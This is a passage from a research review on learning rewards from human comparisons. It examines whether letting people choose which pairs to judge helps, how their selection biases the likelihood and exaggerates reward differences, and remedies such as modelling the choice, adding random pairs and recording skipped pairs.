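The comparison again changes both the format and the selector, and has no condition in which an algorithm picks the clusters. The savings mostly reflect how many training pairs a ranking produces. Zhang and colleagues present CLRVis as a way to collect feedback in batches, and mention only in their discussion that users can also look for states where they expect the reward to be more subtle.

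Their robots also sometimes got stuck in poor behaviour, as Kompatscher and colleagues' did when every cross-pair became training data. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the states on the map weren't varied enough, so they let the robot switch to random actions partway through each attempt. If they were right, a good choice of queries depends partly on what the robot has already done, since a trainer can't select a behaviour that isn't on the map.

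### Skipping a pair, or taking the easier one

People can also have a much smaller say in which comparisons they answer, most simply by being allowed to skip some. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that the pairs with the greatest ensemble disagreement often looked identical to people, so the researchers let users skip such pairs and showed them more randomly chosen pairs.

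*DAPPER* (2025) measured how common the problem is. Participants saw the behaviour of two policies and had to say which was closer to a target, or that they couldn't tell. When the policies were most similar, participants said they couldn't tell about 60% of the time. Above a certain difference between the policies, every participant answered correctly. At that 60% rate, each usable answer about the closest pairs takes about two and a half questions on average, so an algorithm that ignores difficulty may be much less efficient than its results with simulated answers suggest.

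In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let the person choose which comparison to answer. Their distinguishability query shows her two pairs of clips. She says which pair is easier to judge, then judges only that one. An algorithm still picks the two pairs, so the person makes only the final selection. An earlier version of the paper introduced the idea at a 2024 workshop.

The choice of which pair to judge also provides information. Suppose the clips in one pair deserve scores of 5 and 1, and those in the other 3 and 2. A person who finds the first pair easier is in effect reporting that its difference, 4, is larger than the second pair's difference of 1. An ordinary answer reveals only which clip is better. The machine therefore also learns that the second pair is closer in score, although the person never judges it.

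Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard benchmarks, especially on classical control tasks, where the strength of a preference matters most. The gain per minute is less obvious. The new query's two yes-or-no answers contain at most two bits, the same maximum as two ordinary comparisons of the same four clips. The new query is more efficient only if people can tell which pair is easier to judge more quickly or reliably than they can judge the harder pair, or if knowing the strength of a preference improves the reward model more than a second preference would.

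Choosing easy comparisons also risks leaving out the ones the machine needs. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that nobody can recover a person's preferences exactly without seeing her decide cases arbitrarily close to her decision boundary, which are probably the hardest ones for her. A trainer in a hurry may keep to easy questions, which reveal less about her preferences. The distinguishability query reduces this risk because the algorithm can make sure that both pairs it offers are useful.

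### The missing experiment

Testing whether people choose comparisons well would require an experiment that changes only the selector. Arranging the existing results by format and selector shows where evidence is missing.

| | Machine selects | Person selects |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs** | Kompatscher and colleagues' simulation and user study | No test in either study |
| **Groups** | Kompatscher and colleagues' simulation | Their simulation (with true rewards); their user study (about a third of comparisons) |

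The missing condition is the most ordinary one, in which a person looks through the clips, picks two and says which is better. Without it, we can't tell whether letting people choose comparisons helps only when they compare groups of clips. A person may be good at finding two clusters that differ in an interesting way but no better than an algorithm at picking two clips from 200.

Recent work comes no closer to comparing human and machine selection. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) improves machine selection by constructing pairs instead of searching a pool. Its model of the person allows for unreliable answers when two options are nearly identical or entirely different. Human choice would fit naturally here, since people can tell which options they can compare, but the algorithm selects the pairs. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective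 Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews methods that help a decision-maker balance conflicting goals. These methods select questions at random, for diversity, around the current best solution or by active learning. The review does not list selection by the decision-maker.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) gives people more control by letting them state limits on each goal. In a user study, these users reached better solutions than people who answered pairwise comparisons. They rated the mental effort at 3.75, compared with 2.25 for ranking all the options, and a behavioural measure of their confidence did not clearly exceed that of the other methods until the last of four trials. The study also changed the form of the feedback, so it can't isolate the effect of choice. But it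 suggests that a single short session, like the one in Kompatscher and colleagues' study, may understate the value of a tool that takes practice.

A clean test would have the same people compare pairs of clips from the same fixed pool under three conditions. The participant would pick the pairs in one condition, a good algorithm would pick them in another, and the third would use random pairs. The pool has to stay fixed because a robot that learns during the session produces new clips, so early luck would give one method better clips for the rest of the session. All conditions should show the same chart, since an overview of the clips may improve people's answers even when they don't pick the pairs.

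The experimenters should record the time spent finding a pair separately from the time spent judging it, so that they can calculate how the result would change for tasks where each judgment takes longer, such as comparing two medical answers. They should test the reward models on comparisons that neither the participants nor the algorithm selected. With a fixed pool, they could also train many robots on each person's answers, which would average out much of the randomness of reinforcement learning without taking more of the participants' time.

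A fourth condition would show each participant the pairs that someone else had picked, as in the yoked designs of the laboratory studies. If a reward model learns as much from these participants' answers as from those of the people who picked the pairs, the benefit of letting people choose comes from the pairs themselves. If it learns less, people must answer better when they have picked the pairs themselves.

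Some of the necessary data may already exist in the machine-selected blocks that Mirenzi and Admoni left out of their published analysis. Kompatscher and colleagues also offer their user-study data on request. If their logs record which comparisons the experts found themselves and which the machine suggested, someone could train separate reward models on equal numbers of each and test both on the same clips. This would compare human and machine selection with the same people, clips and format, although it would not be a randomised experiment because participants decided when to ignore a suggestion.

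## Statistical analysis: how human selection changes what the answers mean

Pairs that people found and pairs that a machine suggested can be compared fairly only if an answer means the same thing in both cases. Standard reward-model training depends on this assumption because it fits scores to the answers without accounting for how each pair was selected. The assumption is safe when an algorithm selects the pairs, but it can fail when a person does.

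### The two-factor likelihood

For a candidate reward r, the probability of a whole record of queries and answers is a product with two factors for each query:

P(record | r) = ∏ P(qₜ | hₜ, r) · P(aₜ | qₜ, r).

Here qₜ is the query at step t, aₜ is the answer, and hₜ is the history of earlier queries and answers. The first factor is the probability of choosing this query, and the second is the probability of this answer, which usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model.

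An algorithm chooses each pair using only the history. Given that history, its choice does not depend on what the person wants, so the first factor is the same for every candidate reward and training can ignore it, however unusual the algorithm's choices are. A person who knows what she wants may let that influence which pair she chooses. The first factor then depends on r, and the choice is itself evidence about the reward.

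Statisticians have the same problem with missing data. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) studied it in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, with 5,400 users of Yahoo's online radio service who normally chose which songs to rate. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

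Marlin and colleagues then asked the users to rate ten songs drawn at random. High ratings were far rarer for these songs than for the ones users had chosen to rate. When a song appeared in both sets, though, the user's two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference came from which songs people rated rather than from a change in their opinions. Part of the difference arose before users decided whether to rate a song, because they could steer the station towards music they liked.

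A rating concerns a single item, so we can infer little about comparisons from the size of this effect. But the effect is a good reason not to assume that people choose queries without regard to their preferences.

### When the choice does not affect the answer

Human selection does the least harm when a trainer chooses a pair because of what she wants, then judges it with the same chance of error as if someone else had chosen it. The usual fit remains valid because the second factor is still correct, and it discards only the information in her choice of pair.

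Suppose the delivery robot's weight w on speed is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The trainer can pick a pair with a threshold of 0.29 or one with a threshold of 0.71. She picks the first and prefers the faster route. If the features differ by ten points in total, as before, someone with w = 0.3 would give this answer 52.5% of the time, and someone with w = 0.7 would 98% of the time. Based on the answer alone, 0.7 is therefore almost twice as likely as 0.3.

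If the machine's model includes the fact that trainers pick the pair closer to their own weight four times in five, the choice of pair favours 0.3 by four to one. Together, the choice and the answer favour 0.3 by about two to one, although the answer alone is evidence against 0.3. The usual fit would still find the right weight with more answers, because a trainer with w = 0.3 prefers the safer route almost half the time, and each such answer favours 0.3 by 29 to one.

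A trainer who picks clips from a chart watches them before selecting them, so she has probably formed an opinion about the pair by the time she submits the comparison.

### Submitting only clear cases

A trainer who submits only the pairs she feels sure about changes the second factor as well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which the difference in reward between two options can be recovered from p, the share of people who prefer the first:

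r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

One condition is that the assignment of pairs is unrelated to how people would answer them. A trainer who withholds doubtful answers violates it.

Suppose the true difference is 1, so that 73 of 100 judgments favour A. The trainer submits 60 of them, of which 57, or 95%, favour A, and the formula gives a difference of 2.9. Every submitted answer honestly reports her judgment, but the reward model has learned a difference almost three times the true one.

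The size of the error depends on how well the person's confidence tracks her mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to assuming that she feels the true difference plus random noise from a logistic distribution. If she submits a pair only when the felt difference exceeds a cut-off in either direction, the fitted difference can be at most twice the true one, however high the cut-off. Agreement would then rise from 73% to no more than 88%. Reaching 95% would require confidence that tracks her mistakes more closely, or noise with fewer extreme values.

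Exaggerating every difference by the same factor does not change which behaviour scores best, but it can matter for language models. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and a larger reward makes that penalty relatively weaker.

Exaggeration is more serious when it affects some weights more than others. Suppose the trainer values a point of speed and a point of safety equally, but is selective only about speed comparisons. The reward model may learn a weight of 2.9 for speed and 1 for safety. The robot would then give up nearly three points of safety for one point of speed.

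Dataset builders can introduce the same bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) presents human comparisons of language model responses. It excludes the 22% of samples in which annotators disagreed and the overall preference was zero, because they might add noise. But disagreement among annotators is also evidence that two responses are about equally good, and removing these samples leaves too few near-ties in the training data.

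### Gaps in coverage

People may also avoid whole regions of the option space because the options there are dull, unpleasant or hard to judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions include positivity, meaning that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. No text dataset can satisfy this literally, so they require it only for combinations of the underlying features that matter to people. For example, if professional questions always come with formal answers, no amount of such data can show whether people like the formality or merely accept it.

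Suppose a trainer compares only slow routes, and the faster of each pair is always better. A linear reward fitted to her answers keeps rising with speed, including at speeds she would consider dangerous. Policy training favours high rewards, so it will push the robot towards those speeds. More comparisons of slow routes would reduce the reward model's uncertainty without correcting the error.

Large datasets can have uneven coverage too. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appear more than 50 times in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between generated images, account for 34.9% of its comparisons.

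Pooling answers from several people creates another problem when each person writes her own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask specialised questions and prefer responses full of jargon. Lay users rarely ask such questions, so a reward model trained on the pooled data may learn that everyone wants jargon in responses to specialised questions. Assigning prompts to people at random would prevent this. Otherwise, the model has to account for who is answering.

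### Treating the choice as evidence

A model of how people choose could recover the information that the usual fit discards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general formula for learning from human behaviour. A person picks an option c from a set C, and each option corresponds to some robot behaviour ψ(c). The probability of her choice is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

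where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and a very large β means she always picks the best. With two clips and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

The same formula also applies to less obvious signals. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue. If she could also have corrected its path, her decision not to is informative too. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of feedback a "meta-choice" and model it as a separate, earlier step.

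The test used simulated people and a robot that had to reach a goal without crossing lava. When every available correction led through lava, the person's best response was to switch the robot off. Compared with a robot that ignored the rejected corrections, one that took them into account became more certain that lava was bad and chose better paths in new environments. This advantage grew as the simulated people became better at choosing which type of feedback to give.

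Their experiment did not cover the choice of pairs. Comparing two terrible clips may be very useful, so a trainer does not pick a pair because its clips are good. A model of how she chooses pairs would have to replace the reward in the formula with how much she expects the machine to learn from the answer, which depends on what she believes it has already learned.

The analysis must also account for which options she considered. If a chart contains 200 clips and she opened only 30, she did not reject the other 170. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that when a robot's inference uses the wrong set of options, the harm varies widely with the kind of mistake, and under some conditions the expected loss is zero.

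### Assuming too deliberate a teacher

Modelling how the trainer chooses pairs can also make the machine's estimate worse. In the two-weight example, suppose the trainer's true weight is 0.7, but she keeps comparing the pair with a threshold of 0.29 because it is at the top of the screen. After five comparisons, she has probably preferred the faster route every time, and those answers favour 0.7 by 23 to one. But if the machine assumes that she picks the pair whose threshold is closer to her own weight four times in five, it treats each choice of pair as evidence for 0.3 and ends up favouring 0.3 by 44 to one.

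Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations. When the simulated person chose the type of feedback at random, assuming that the choice was deliberate led to large errors. When the person was at least moderately deliberate, misjudging how deliberate she was made the robot's beliefs only slightly less accurate.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for a robot to mistake a pedagogic person for a literal one or the reverse. A literal person does what is best for her, while a pedagogic person acts to teach the robot. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal to learn whether walking on grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose she takes the pavement. With even prior odds, a robot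 that assumes she is literal should believe with probability 2/3 that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic will be certain of it, and will be wrong if grass is allowed and she just happened to take the pavement.

They prove that the literal assumption is safer in any task where person and robot share the same payoff. The proof compares four combinations:

1. With a pedagogic person, a robot that interprets her correctly does at least as well as a literal robot, because its response is the best one to her behaviour.
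2. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because her teaching improves on literal behaviour.
3. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, again because its response is the best one.

So a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

Milli and Dragan then used existing data from 60 people who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some participants were only trying to collect points, while others knew that a learner would see their path. The literal robot inferred which colours were safe better than the pedagogic robot did in the first group. It also did slightly better in the group that was trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. One reason is that the pedagogic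 model described only 70.0% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Milli and Dragan note that this explains only part of the result, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help.

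These participants gave demonstrations, not comparisons, but the proof also applies to comparisons chosen to teach. It supports ignoring the trainer's choice of pairs unless there is good evidence of how the trainer chooses. It does not cover a trainer who withholds doubtful pairs, because withholding them may not improve what a machine learns if it takes the answers literally.

### Changing how people answer

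Another approach is to influence people to answer the way the preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a simulated delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). The van lost points for moving, gained a few for collecting coins, and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short paths.

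The researchers tried to steer answers towards one of two preference models. Under "partial return", people prefer the path that has earned more points so far. Under "regret", they prefer the path whose decisions are closer to the best possible. A path where a van collects a coin while driving away from its destination may be preferred under partial return but not under regret.

The table shows the percentage of answers that each model predicted correctly, without and with the attempt to influence people.

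| Method | Participants per condition | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's value under the model | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training people to apply the model | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then comparisons in a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing participants the values had a large effect, but this requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Training worked for both models in the original game. In the new game it worked only for partial return, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. Participants trained on regret found it harder to stay focused. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return, while asking about "better decision-making"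 had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither the decision-making question nor a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved answers towards its intended model.

Better conformity did not always produce a better reward model. In the original game, rewards learned from people trained on partial return led to good driving less often than those learned from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of partial return, which can leave the reward underdetermined. The trained participants also agreed with the partial-return rule only moderately (4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for regret). Training people to follow a formula may therefore yield consistent answers that misrepresent what they want.

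The choice of which answers and participants to keep affected the data, even though participants did not select their own pairs. The analysis excluded "can't tell" answers, which made up 27 of 500 in the control group of the training experiment, compared with three and nine in the trained groups. It also excluded 19 of 49 participants in that experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment, mainly for poor understanding or inattention. The results therefore describe fairly careful participants.

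Similar training might teach people to choose pairs regardless of how sure they feel. This is plausible because Cakmak and Thomaz found that a rule of thumb improved people's teaching examples, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test the idea.

### Random pairs and records of skipped ones

A simpler remedy is to mix some random pairs with the chosen ones and require an answer to each, with "about equal" as an option. Random pairs cover the whole pool, including the parts a trainer would avoid. They also make it possible to measure exaggeration. If options that differ by one point of speed get 95% agreement among chosen pairs but 73% among random ones, the trainer has been selective. Forty answers about such random pairs would be enough to detect this gap, since their standard error is about seven percentage points. But the model learns little from many of the random pairs, especially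 in robot tasks.

Recording skipped pairs takes the trainer almost no effort. In the earlier example, she submitted 60 judgments and skipped 40. Counting each skip as half a vote for each option gives A 77 votes out of 100, and the fitted difference falls from 2.9 to 1.2, close to the true value of 1. This works only if she skipped those pairs because they were close. A trainer may also skip a pair of long legal opinions because she cannot judge them, so the interface should ask for the reason. A log of which clips she opened would show which options she considered.

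Random pairs are even more important for testing than for training. If the trainer who chose the training pairs also chooses the test pairs, both sets share the same bias, and a reward model that exaggerates clear differences will appear accurate. Marlin and colleagues therefore trained their models on songs that users had chosen to rate and tested them on random songs. On the random songs, models that accounted for how users chose songs predicted ratings significantly better than models that did not.

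A random test set must be fairly large. With 100 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is over four percentage points, which could hide a useful difference between two ways of choosing queries. Testing both reward models on the same pairs reduces the number of pairs needed. The test should also include new pairs from the trained policy, because a random sample of the original pool cannot reveal a reward model's errors on behaviour absent from that pool.
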